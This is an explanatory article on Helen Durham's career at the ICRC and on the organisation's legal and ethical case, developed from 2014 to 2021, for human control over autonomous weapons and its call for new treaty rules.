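# Helen Durham and the ICRC on human control over autonomous weapons

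## Helen Durham, the ICRC and the law on new weapons

Helen Durham is an Australian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. From 2014 to 2022 she ran the law and policy department of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. During those years, governments met in Geneva to discuss weapons that pick out and strike targets without a person choosing them. The ICRC at first asked whether existing law was clear enough for such weapons, and in May 2021 it called for a new treaty. Durham has published little on the subject herself, but the ICRC lawyers who worked on it were in her department.

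### A career in the laws of war

Durham started out as a labour lawyer for building workers. In *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*, a 2025 Devpolicy Talks podcast interview, she traced her change of direction to the 1990s, when a friend went to the former Yugoslavia and wanted to find out what women there needed. The women asked for the law to make clear that rape was a war crime. Durham collected evidence from refugees for the war crimes tribunal, then wrote a doctorate on the prosecution of such crimes at the University of Melbourne, spending part of that time at New York University.

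Durham then worked for the Red Cross in Australia and the Pacific for years. As the ICRC's legal adviser for the Pacific, she covered 16 countries and helped governments that wanted to join treaties, write the legislation and train their soldiers. Tonga's deputy prime minister told her to stop talking about Geneva, which made people there think of cuckoo clocks and chocolate. She responded with a project that collected Pacific customs for limiting suffering in war. She also headed the ICRC's office in Australia and directed international law and strategy at Australian Red Cross, according to *Helen Durham*, a biography from the Standing Commission, a governing body of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. In 1998 she took part in the negotiations that produced the International Criminal Court. States adopted the court's statute that year and it took effect in 2002, although some short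 biographies, including the Victorian Government's *Dr Helen Durham AO*, date the court to 2007.

In 2013, before she moved to Geneva, Durham chaired a panel in Canberra to launch an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on new technologies and warfare. The panel included Knut Dörmann, then head of the ICRC's legal division, and an Australian air force officer who directed a military law centre. According to the ICRC's *Australia* (2013), a notice of the event, they discussed autonomous robots, nanotechnology, non-lethal weapons and how states review new weapons. Durham's role suggests that she knew the subject, but the notice includes none of her remarks and so doesn't show what she thought about it.

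Durham became director of the ICRC's law and policy department on 1 July 2014, as the ICRC (2014) announced the day before. She was the first woman, and the first person from outside Switzerland, to run the department in the organisation's 150 years. She says the director-general told her that the ICRC already had hundreds of formal Swiss gentlemen and wanted someone who would change things. She served two four-year terms. Nils Melzer, until then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, was due to take over on 1 July 2022, according to the ICRC (2022). Since July 2023 Durham has been chief executive of RedR Australia, which trains specialists and sends them to humanitarian crises.

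### What the ICRC can do and what only states can do

The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, not a government or part of the United Nations. Its unusual standing comes from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined and which give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement also give it the tasks of spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing its development. On this basis, the ICRC interprets the law, advises governments and armed forces, and recommends new rules.

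The ICRC's Assembly governs the organisation and appoints the directors. Its Directorate, which had six members when Durham joined, runs the work. Durham's department had about 500 people. She described it as 150 lawyers, about 40 of them in Geneva and the rest in conflict zones, about 100 former military officers who dealt with armed forces, and some diplomats and policy advisers. The director of operations had 16,000 people, and the two departments could hinder each other's work. For example, a government may be slower to let an aid convoy through if ICRC lawyers have just told it that it should not use a particular weapon.

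The need for access also explains why the ICRC keeps so much of this work confidential. "Neutrality is a trade-off for access," Durham said in *Law and peace*, a 2014 interview in the South Sydney Herald. ICRC staff can enter a prison partly because they do not testify afterwards about what they saw there. Durham signed many confidentiality clauses, and told the podcast that she cannot talk about much of what the ICRC does.

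The ICRC cannot legislate. States negotiate and adopt treaties, which bind the states that agree to them. Two projects from Durham's time had opposite outcomes because the decision lay with states. The ICRC wanted a regular forum where states would report on how they apply the Geneva Conventions, which have no reporting system of their own. The plan failed because a group of states, probably led by Russia and Iran in Durham's recollection, feared that the forum would become punitive. The ICRC also pushed for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a majority of states negotiated one in 2017 without the countries that possess such weapons. Durham accepted that those countries would not sign ("You don't get smokers to develop anti-smoking law") but thought the treaty gave others a norm to work towards.

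### Autonomous weapons and the rules of attack

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. It calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". A weapon that only steers itself does not meet the definition, and artificial intelligence is not required. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, explains how these weapons work in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, and software compares what they detect with a stored "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon does not know specifically what it will hit, or precisely when and where.

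Navies have used weapons of this kind for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, has an automatic mode that detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, because a sailor would have too little time to approve each shot. The crew decides when to turn that mode on and can turn it off. A remotely piloted drone may fly on autopilot, but a person watching the video performs the critical functions of picking the target and releasing the weapon. The drone would become an autonomous weapon if its owner handed those two functions to software, and Davison reports that armed forces are interested in doing so.

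This broad definition covers weapons that few people object to. Davison even counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. It is harder to agree on what else such weapons may strike, where, and under how much supervision.

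Three rules of IHL apply to any attack, whatever the weapon. *Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so a commander who wants to destroy an ammunition truck needs good grounds for believing that it is carrying ammunition for the enemy rather than civilian goods. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Even if the truck is a military objective, attacking it may be unlawful while it is parked outside a full clinic. *Precautions in attack* require the commander to verify the target, to choose a method and a time that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful.

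The right answer can change within minutes if the truck drives off or a school bus pulls up beside it. Davison writes that the law asks combatants for "context-dependent, evaluative legal judgments" about a specific attack. But the user of an autonomous weapon has to make those judgements before knowing what will set it off.

### How the Geneva talks work

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Many supporters of new law want a sixth protocol to cover autonomous weapons. The CCW has 128 member countries, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

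The talks began as informal meetings of experts, which the member states mandated in 2013. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations, though countries outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may attend, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*. The group reports to the annual meeting of the member states. A review conference takes the larger decisions roughly every five years.

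All these bodies decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no member state objects. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week of the November 2026 review conference, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, it used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but Stanciuc's news report gives the same outcome, with the experts due to report in 2028. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

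They reused a verb from the group's 2021 instructions. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records that the previous review conference told the group that year to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

The negotiations for the nuclear ban avoided this obstacle because they were launched by the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, though probably without some of the states building the weapons.

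### "Meaningful human control" and the two Article 36s

Much of the Geneva debate has been about the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons do, brought the phrase into use in 2013 with a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. Richard Moyes, also of Article 36, set out the elements of such control in a 2016 paper. By 2021 the phrase had become shorthand for the purpose of a treaty. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, takes regulation to mean a binding obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. States still do not agree on what would make control meaningful. The ICRC more often uses the phrase "human control", meaning the human judgement and influence over a weapon's use that law and ethics require.

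The organisation Article 36 is named after a treaty article, and the two are easy to confuse. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. This check is known as a weapons review. The treaty article does not mention human control or autonomy. A diplomat who says that Article 36 is sufficient means that weapons reviews are enough, whereas the organisation wants new law.

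### Durham's words and the ICRC's

Durham's own statements on autonomous weapons consist of a few interviews and remarks, mostly from 2014, 2019 and 2025. In the 2025 podcast, she recalled working with the ICRC's president on the call for a treaty. She said the ICRC had spent ten years asking states where in the chain of decisions a human should be, and pressed for new law when it got no satisfactory answer. Her recollection, given four years after the event, is good evidence that she helped promote the ICRC's 2021 position, but it does not establish who drafted it.

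ICRC staff members published work under their own names. Kathleen Lawand headed the unit that deals with weapons law, Davison advised on science and policy, and Netta Goussac was a legal adviser. Davison and Goussac wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) with two researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which published it jointly with the ICRC. Durham was responsible for this work as director of the department that handled the subject, but that role did not make her an author of the department's papers.

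The ICRC issued its formal positions in its own name. Peter Maurer, then its president, announced the 2021 position in a speech to diplomats, as Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* reported the following week. Speeches by Maurer and his successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, also commit the institution. The position papers of 2025 and 2026 and the statement of November 2026 appeared after Durham had left and are evidence only of the ICRC's view.

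## Why the ICRC says law and ethics require human control

### Durham's own statements

In September 2014, two months after becoming director, Durham spoke about autonomous weapons in Sanremo, Italy, where the ICRC and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law hold a yearly meeting of military lawyers, officials and academics. Her keynote was mostly about fighting in cities, and she discussed new technology last. She said that IHL applies to every new weapon, but that lawyers needed to reflect on whether the existing rules were "sufficiently clear and applicable" for cyber operations and autonomous weapons. She also recalled that two earlier Sanremo meetings had asked for guidance on existing law rather than new rules.

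Durham also closed the meeting, after a panel on autonomous weapons. She noted a "deep discomfort", in the room and outside it, at letting machines make life-or-death decisions with little or no human involvement, but said this might not always be the real question and that people needed to be clear about which weapons they meant. She said the international community would have to decide how much human control to require, considering morality as well as law. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015) prints both speeches with a note that Durham did not revise them, so the exact wording may not be hers. She did not ask for a treaty or propose a level of control in either speech.

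By 2019 Durham was asking states to act. That year she wrote *Black magic, zombies and dragons*, an essay for the ICRC's law and policy blog that compares new weapons to the dragons in the television series *Game of Thrones*. The comparison is a little awkward, because when a dragon burns a crowded city in the series, a queen is riding it and has chosen to burn the city, so the attack is under human control. Durham worried that an arms race would lead states to field artificial intelligence (AI) before they had thought through the risks. AI should "augment – not replace" human judgement, she wrote, and the ICRC was still calling for internationally agreed limits. The blog carries a disclaimer that its posts are not ICRC policy, but Durham wrote as "we" and her line about augmenting judgement closely follows an ICRC paper from that June.

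Her other speeches add little. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's programme, *Whither the human in armed conflict?* (2019), Durham opened and closed that year's Sanremo meeting, which included a session on how much human control existing rules require. The institute has published the proceedings, but neither the programme nor the online summary gives her remarks. The Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019) has a video of a June lecture with the same title as the essay, but no transcript. An ICRC newsletter describes the lecture as a call to inspire belief in international law through its successes, and does not mention autonomous weapons. The short description in the ICRC's *Helen Durham at TEDxSydney* says only that she argued that even wars must have limits. The detailed reasoning is in her colleagues' work and in ICRC papers.

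### The legal argument

IHL binds people, not machines. In its June 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC argues that combatants cannot transfer their legal duties to software. Lawand had said much the same at Sanremo in 2014, adding that the precautions an attacker must take depend on what the human planner can do, not on what the weapon can do.

Few governments would dispute this, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough. Somebody always programs an autonomous weapon and orders its use, and Lawand acknowledged that some lawyers think this is sufficient. The ICRC's case therefore also depends on Davison's point that the rules of attack require judgements about a specific attack. A general decision that enemy vehicles are legitimate targets does not show that a particular vehicle is a legitimate target today, or that destroying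 it is worth the likely harm to people nearby.

Peter Asaro, a scholar of media and technology at the New School in New York, told the 2014 meeting that IHL lawyers still disagreed about when a civilian who helps fighters becomes a lawful target, and asked what rule a programmer was then supposed to write. Lawand relied partly on the roboticists' view that humans would outperform machines at qualitative judgement for the foreseeable future. AI has improved so much since 2014 that this is now a weak argument. The ICRC's 2019 argument is stronger because it holds even if software can estimate civilian harm well. The law would still make a person responsible for deciding whether that harm was excessive.

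The judgement must also be valid when the weapon strikes, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack lasts until then. Lawand warned that an estimate made before launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon takes to strike, especially where people are moving about.

Users must therefore be able to foresee and limit what the weapon will do, which requires understanding both the weapon and the place where they are using it. The ICRC's formal position (2021) begins by tracing the risks of autonomous weapons to "the difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects". Good design does not remove the requirement. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on the ICRC's approach, explains that human decisions at earlier stages cannot substitute for control when someone uses the weapon. Machine learning makes a weapon's behaviour even harder to foresee.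 In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC doubts that a weapon that keeps changing how it functions could ever pass a weapons review, since the tests would apply to a version that no longer existed.

The most contestable part of this reasoning is what counts as "an attack". If the whole mission counts as one attack, a commander can make a single assessment at launch that covers everything the weapon may hit. The ICRC's argument is much stronger if each strike is a separate attack, because one assessment can rarely cover them all.

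Even then it does not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. Lawand thought it unhelpful to ask whether the whole category was unlawful, and borrowed an example from two legal scholars. A weapon meant for killing people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell combatants from civilians. The same weapon might be lawful in a place without civilians, but only if there were limits on where it could operate and probably for how long, because few places stay free of civilians. Lawand added that if the conditions for lawful use were too narrow or complicated for real operations, it might be better to prohibit the weapon altogether.

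### An invented example

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander knows that enemy armoured personnel carriers are crossing a farming district where 500 civilians live, and at dawn launches one loitering munition over 20 square kilometres of the district. For six hours it will look for a vehicle whose heat and radar outline match a carrier's, and it will strike the first match. Nobody supervises it after launch. This imagined case fits the ICRC's general description of autonomous weapons, in which the user supplies a target description, an area and a period.

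The commander can judge the profile under the rule of distinction. Tests may show how often the sensor confuses the carrier with a lorry or a harvester, and intelligence may show that no civilian in the district owns anything similar. But at launch the commander cannot judge the particular vehicle that will set off the strike, which might be an armoured ambulance on the same chassis or a carrier whose crew is trying to surrender.

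Proportionality is harder. Suppose that the warhead endangers anyone within 50 metres, an area of about 0.008 square kilometres, or one part in 2,500 of the search area. If all 500 residents were spread evenly over the search area, the average number inside the circle would be 0.2. But people and vehicles both keep to roads, and by nine o'clock a carrier may be driving past a full market. The law judges commanders by the harm they could expect, not by the harm that results, so they may rely on an estimate, but this one gives them very little information about the place where the weapon will strike. The military advantage weighed against that harm can change too. Destroying a carrier on its way to an assault may be valuable at dawn and nearly worthless at eleven, if the enemy has already pulled out.

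The commander has the most room to act on precautions, and can redraw the area to leave out the village, end the mission before the market opens, or choose a smaller warhead. These steps may greatly reduce the danger, but the commander still cannot verify the particular target or call off the strike. A video link would restore much of that ability if someone were watching it and had time to intervene. If that person had to approve each strike, the munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense.

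A ten-minute flight over empty desert would raise far fewer problems, because little could change after launch. The ICRC points out that a cruise missile may also fly for a long time, but its user has chosen a specific target, so delay alone is not the problem. The legal argument therefore supports limits on targets, places and duration, along with requirements for supervision. These rules would be strict in a populated district but could be fairly loose at sea.

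### The ethical argument

The ICRC also thinks that compliance with the rules of attack may not be enough. On 28 and 29 August 2017 it brought 14 outside experts to Geneva to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. They included philosophers, roboticists, UN disarmament staff and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. The list of participants includes nobody from a national government or armed force. Five ICRC staff members attended, including Lawand and Davison but not Durham. Davison prepared the 2018 report, which summarises the discussion and adds further research. The ICRC notes that the conclusions are its own and not necessarily those of the participants. It submitted the report to the GGE meeting of April 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). The ICRC already wanted limits on these weapons, so the report is best read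 as its own argument and not as the findings of a neutral panel.

Ethics enters the law through the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899 and is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it. Where treaties do not cover a case, the clause protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". States therefore cannot assume that something is allowed because no treaty forbids it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or is only an ethical guide. The ICRC leaves that question open and argues instead from history, since moral revulsion helped produce the treaties against blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997.

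Polls show widespread unease about autonomous weapons but not an agreed moral rule, so it is difficult to know what the public conscience requires. The ICRC cites a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Opposition ranged from 69% in Russia to 31% in India. The ICRC warns that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, and that people may understand the questions differently.

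The report's central idea is human agency, meaning that each use of force should result from a person's intention. Someone who lays a landmine knows where it is but not who will step on it or when, and the ICRC sees landmines as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. The ICRC wants a direct connection between a person's reasons for activating a weapon and the results of the specific attack. It does not think it is enough that humans developed the weapon and switched it on. The report does not specify exactly when this connection is lost, and some of the experts' arguments imply that nobody could.

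Moral responsibility depends on the same connection. A court might hold the commander in the invented example liable for launching the munition. But if the family of a dead driver asked why the weapon had struck that vehicle, "it matched the profile" would explain the strike but not justify it. A soldier looking at the driver could have held fire out of humanity even if the shot was lawful, whereas the munition attacks anything that matches the profile.

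The third argument is that, for the sake of human dignity, it matters how people die in war as well as whether they do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told states in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against humans reduces those humans to objects. On this view, letting a machine decide wrongs the person whatever the outcome.

These concerns are strongest for weapons aimed at people, partly for a practical reason. A tank has a recognisable shape, but a fighter may look like any farmer, and can no longer lawfully be attacked after surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. In 2018 the ICRC found it "highly doubtful" that anyone could program a weapon to identify enemy combatants. Even if someone managed it, the moral objection would remain, because the sensor would still be matching a human being. The ICRC concluded that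 the ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons entirely. It was more tentative about weapons aimed at objects, which also kill the people inside vehicles and buildings, but thought that ethics might limit some of their uses too.

### What dignity adds to the legal case

An autonomous weapon that always obeyed the rules would attack only enemy combatants, recognise surrender and never cause excessive civilian harm. If it also worked exactly as its user expected, the legal argument would give little reason to object to it. The ICRC says that even a highly predictable and reliable weapon of this kind could offend against human agency and dignity. The objection based on dignity would therefore remain however much the technology improved, and it extends to combatants, whom the rule of distinction allows an enemy to kill.

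There is some evidence that people hold this objection separately from worries about accidents. Ilse Verdiesen of Delft University of Technology, who attended the Geneva meeting, surveyed Dutch defence ministry staff and members of the American public for a 2017 master's thesis. Lack of respect for human dignity was one of their main objections to autonomous weapons, even when a human-operated drone would have had the same consequences. The ministry staff were about as concerned as the public.

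Ordinary warfare often fails the same test. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each soldier in it, and they may know the soldiers only as coordinates. If dignity requires individual consideration, much lawful fighting violates it. A weaker requirement, that some person intended the attack, may be met by a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at a known enemy position. The ICRC needs a standard between these two, and it uses the "sufficiently direct and close" connection that it also requires for agency, so the appeal to dignity adds little to the argument from agency.

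Dignity adds more to the argument when a person could choose to spare someone. In her 2014 keynote, which was on a different subject, Durham discussed whether soldiers should capture rather than kill fighters who pose no additional risk, a disputed question in IHL. She said that killing an enemy when there was manifestly no need for force would defy the basic notion of humanity. A soldier can recognise that force is unnecessary and hold back. An autonomous weapon removes that choice unless its designers anticipated the situation. Dignity therefore gives a reason for mercy that the three rules of attack do not, although the ICRC believes that the principles of military necessity and humanity already limit unnecessary force against lawful targets.

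The dignity argument is therefore more useful as a reason to make a new rule than as an interpretation of existing ones. It gives states that accept it grounds to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate those weapons become. States can still accept the legal argument for limits if they reject the dignity argument or hope that machines will spare more civilians than soldiers do.

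### Systems that advise commanders

The June 2019 paper extends the argument beyond weapons to AI that armed forces can use to sift intelligence and recommend whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, or what strategy to follow. These "decision support" systems leave the final choice to a person, so they fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC does treat a system as an autonomous weapon if it starts an attack directly.

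The ICRC does not oppose new military technology in itself, and it accepts that such systems may help commanders protect civilians better by giving them faster and fuller information. But a person can approve a recommendation without exercising any judgement. People tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call automation bias, and may feel that responsibility has passed to the machine. Suppose the software in the invented example only marked vehicles on a screen, and an officer had five seconds to approve each strike. The officer would formally be making the decision, but could hardly check the target or look for a market nearby.

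For this reason the ICRC suggests that armed forces may need to design and use these systems to work at "human speed", so that people have time to think and intervene. People also need to know how the systems' advice can go wrong. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, often cannot show how they reached a result, and may have few good examples from real wars to learn from. An enemy may also try to deceive them. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers got an image classifier to label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Newer systems may avoid that mistake, but an officer would still need a way to tell when to doubt them.

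The paper is less definite about advisory systems than about weapons. It asks states to preserve human control and judgement wherever a decision could seriously affect people's lives, especially where IHL has specific rules. It does not specify how much time or information is enough, and it allows for separate rules for particular uses, such as targeting and detention.

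## From a principle to proposed treaty rules, 2015 to 2021

In April 2015, at the second CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons, the ICRC told states that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It spent most of the next six years working out what "human control" would require of someone using such a weapon. It decided only at the end of that period to seek a treaty, and in 2021 it asked states for two bans.

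### The statements of 2015 to 2018

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists Kathleen Lawand as the ICRC's speaker in the general debate. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), its text for that meeting, the ICRC noted broad agreement that humans should keep control of the critical functions. It asked states to settle what would make that control "meaningful or adequate", in which situations, and at which stage between programming and the strike. The ICRC later said it had been calling for internationally agreed limits since 2015, but in April of that year it was still asking for a framework.

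By April 2016 the ICRC was asking for limits on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the third expert meeting, the ICRC urged states to use that December's review conference to direct future work towards deciding where those limits should lie. The speaker is not named in the statement.

In a longer paper for the same meeting, the ICRC (2016) described three ways to proceed. States could improve their own weapons reviews, define a category of problematic weapons and restrict it, or work out what human control requires and derive limits from that. The ICRC preferred the third, along with better weapons reviews. A narrow definition might have led to arguments over where "highly automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, and many experts saw no clear technical difference between them. The paper also listed factors that affect how foreseeable a weapon's effects are,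 including its task, its type of target, its surroundings, how far it moves and for how long, whether it adapts its own behaviour, and whether someone can switch it off. Most of the limits that the ICRC proposed in 2021 are on that list, but as factors to consider rather than as proposed rules.

The same paper addressed the common worry that nobody would be accountable for what an autonomous weapon did. The ICRC thought there might be no such gap as long as a human decided to deploy the weapon. A commander who knowingly launched one with unpredictable effects could be criminally responsible for the violations that followed if the decision was reckless. Programmers would be harder to convict because they might not know where armed forces would later use the weapon, and so might lack the required knowledge or intent.

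At the first GGE session, in 2017, the ICRC said that the law required combatants to keep a "minimum level of human control" over the weapons they use in attacks. In 2016, it had passed on considerations that others had suggested. Its 2017 statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, listed its own: predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and restrictions on tasks, targets, surroundings, time and movement. The operator also had to understand the weapon and the place where it would operate. The published text does not include the speaker's name.

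In its 2018 statement to the second session, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, the ICRC made a stronger legal claim, that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful "by its very nature". The claim applied only to "so-called 'fully autonomous weapon systems'", and the ICRC said states also had to consider the risks of other weapons with autonomy in their critical functions. It added that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, repeating the tentative wording of its ethics report from the same month. If the ICRC read this statement in the opening debate on 9 April, the speaker was a woman listed only as "Ms." in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Knut Dörmann spoke for the ICRC on a panel about military applications that August.

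### What the engineers added

By this time much of the ICRC's case depended on predictability, which it had not yet defined closely. On 7 and 8 June 2018 it brought 14 experts to Geneva to discuss how engineers keep control of civilian machines such as industrial robots and aircraft autopilots. Most were academics in robotics and AI, but the group also included someone from the AI company DeepMind and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the GGE that year. Davison prepared the report of the meeting, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), and its conclusions are the ICRC's own.

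The report separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A highly reliable weapon can still produce unpredictable results. A munition that dives at every vehicle with a certain radar outline might work on every flight, but what it destroyed would depend on which vehicles drove past. All autonomous weapons have this problem because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning is also opaque, which makes the process unpredictable as well as the outcome.

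The two problems call for different remedies. Limits on the task, area and time of operation make the outcome easier to foresee, but they do not make opaque software easier to understand. This helps to explain why the ICRC later proposed limits on many autonomous weapons and a ban on those whose workings are opaque.

The ICRC also concluded that supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, was an absolute minimum but "no panacea". A supervisor needs to know what is happening and must have enough time and a working link or control to act. Even then, the supervisor may lose track of the situation or succumb to automation bias.

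Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since the meeting, but this mainly makes a weapon more reliable. The commander still does not know at launch what will later come into view.

### Eleven principles and an open question

The ICRC presented these findings to the GGE in a 2019 working paper. That March, the ICRC (2019) also told the group that limits on autonomy could be deduced from IHL, and that human control was also an ethical requirement. Meanwhile, states were agreeing on more general language. The GGE adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction in 2019, and the CCW states adopted all eleven that November.

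*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) quotes the four principles that bear most directly on control. IHL applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use complies with international law. States must ensure accountability, in part by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The other seven principles cover weapons reviews, security against hacking and theft, risk assessment, the possible use of the technology to improve compliance with IHL, not describing machines as if they were people, the protection of peaceful technology, and the CCW's suitability as a forum.

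None of this specifies how much a person must know or do before a particular strike. A commander who launches a munition on a superior's orders and accepts responsibility for the result could claim to satisfy the principles, even if nobody watches the munition after launch. The GGE acknowledged this gap in 2019, saying that the type and degree of human–machine interaction needed "further clarification".

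The ICRC welcomed the principles at the November meeting but asked for more. In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), a statement with no named speaker, it said that existing IHL rules "do not provide all the answers". It asked whether weapons designed to use force against people were acceptable at all, whether weapons aimed at objects were acceptable where civilians were at risk, and what limits would deal with unpredictability. It left open whether the limits should be policies, standards or binding rules, but answered these questions in 2021.

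### Three kinds of control

Much of the detail for those answers came from a joint project with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two organisations held a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019, with funding from the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. Those taking part included Peter Asaro, Richard Moyes of Article 36, and Ljupco Jivan Gjorgjinski, who chaired the GGE that year. They worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Two authors from each organisation then wrote the June 2020 report, and Lawand was one of its reviewers. The report represents its authors' views, not the official position of either organisation.

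The workshop participants disagreed about why control was needed. Some saw the measures as a response to immature technology and thought more sophisticated weapons might one day need less control. Others thought the law required human judgement however good the technology became. Boulanin and colleagues report that both camps still accepted the same three kinds of measure as a minimum, which made them a promising basis for rules.

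The first is control over the weapon's parameters of use, meaning what it may strike, where, for how long and with what effect. Designers can restrict the target profile to typical military objects such as tanks, add schools and hospitals to a no-strike list, or make the weapon shut down if it leaves its area. A target profile is not enough by itself, because an object's legal status can change without its appearance changing.

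Users can also control the environment. Navies can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and armies can put up fences and warning signs. Armed forces already do this around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. Controlling the environment is much harder in a town, and even with a fence in place, users must still judge whether an attack is lawful.

Control through human–machine interaction means that people supervise the weapon and can override or deactivate it. If the operator rubber-stamps the software's choice of target, the authors consider the system to be, in effect, an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

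Supervision can take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One armed drone carrying one payload would therefore need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a few people can operate many machines, and full supervision at these staffing levels would remove much of that benefit. The formula is a guide to safe operation, not a legal standard, but it gives some idea of how many people "effective supervision" might require.

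The right mix depends on the situation. If an enemy may jam the radio link, the user has to rely more on narrow targets and automatic shutdown. If missiles are arriving too fast for anyone to approve each shot, the user needs tighter control of the surroundings. In every case, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack.

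The report also argues that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because from that moment the weapon endangers anything in the area that fits the profile, even if the sensors have not found it yet. On this reading, a six-hour search could be a single attack, but the report also says that the assumptions behind the commander's assessment must remain valid after launch.

For weapons aimed at people, controls on the weapon's parameters and surroundings were unlikely to be enough, according to the report. A person would probably have to supervise the weapon in all circumstances, or even control it remotely, in which case it would no longer be autonomous. This reasoning came close to supporting a ban, but the report did not propose one. It left states to choose between new rules, standards and best practice.

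### The May 2021 position

Peter Maurer presented the ICRC's new position to diplomats in an online briefing on 12 May 2021. In its position and background paper, the ICRC recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules containing two prohibitions and a set of limits.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those "designed or used" in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". If users cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit the effects as the law requires, or explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person. Weapons that rely on opaque machine-learning software or change their targeting while in use would be obvious candidates. IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the ICRC presents this ban partly as a clarification of which autonomous weapons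 fall under that rule. The paper sets no threshold for "sufficiently", although by the ICRC's own account every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

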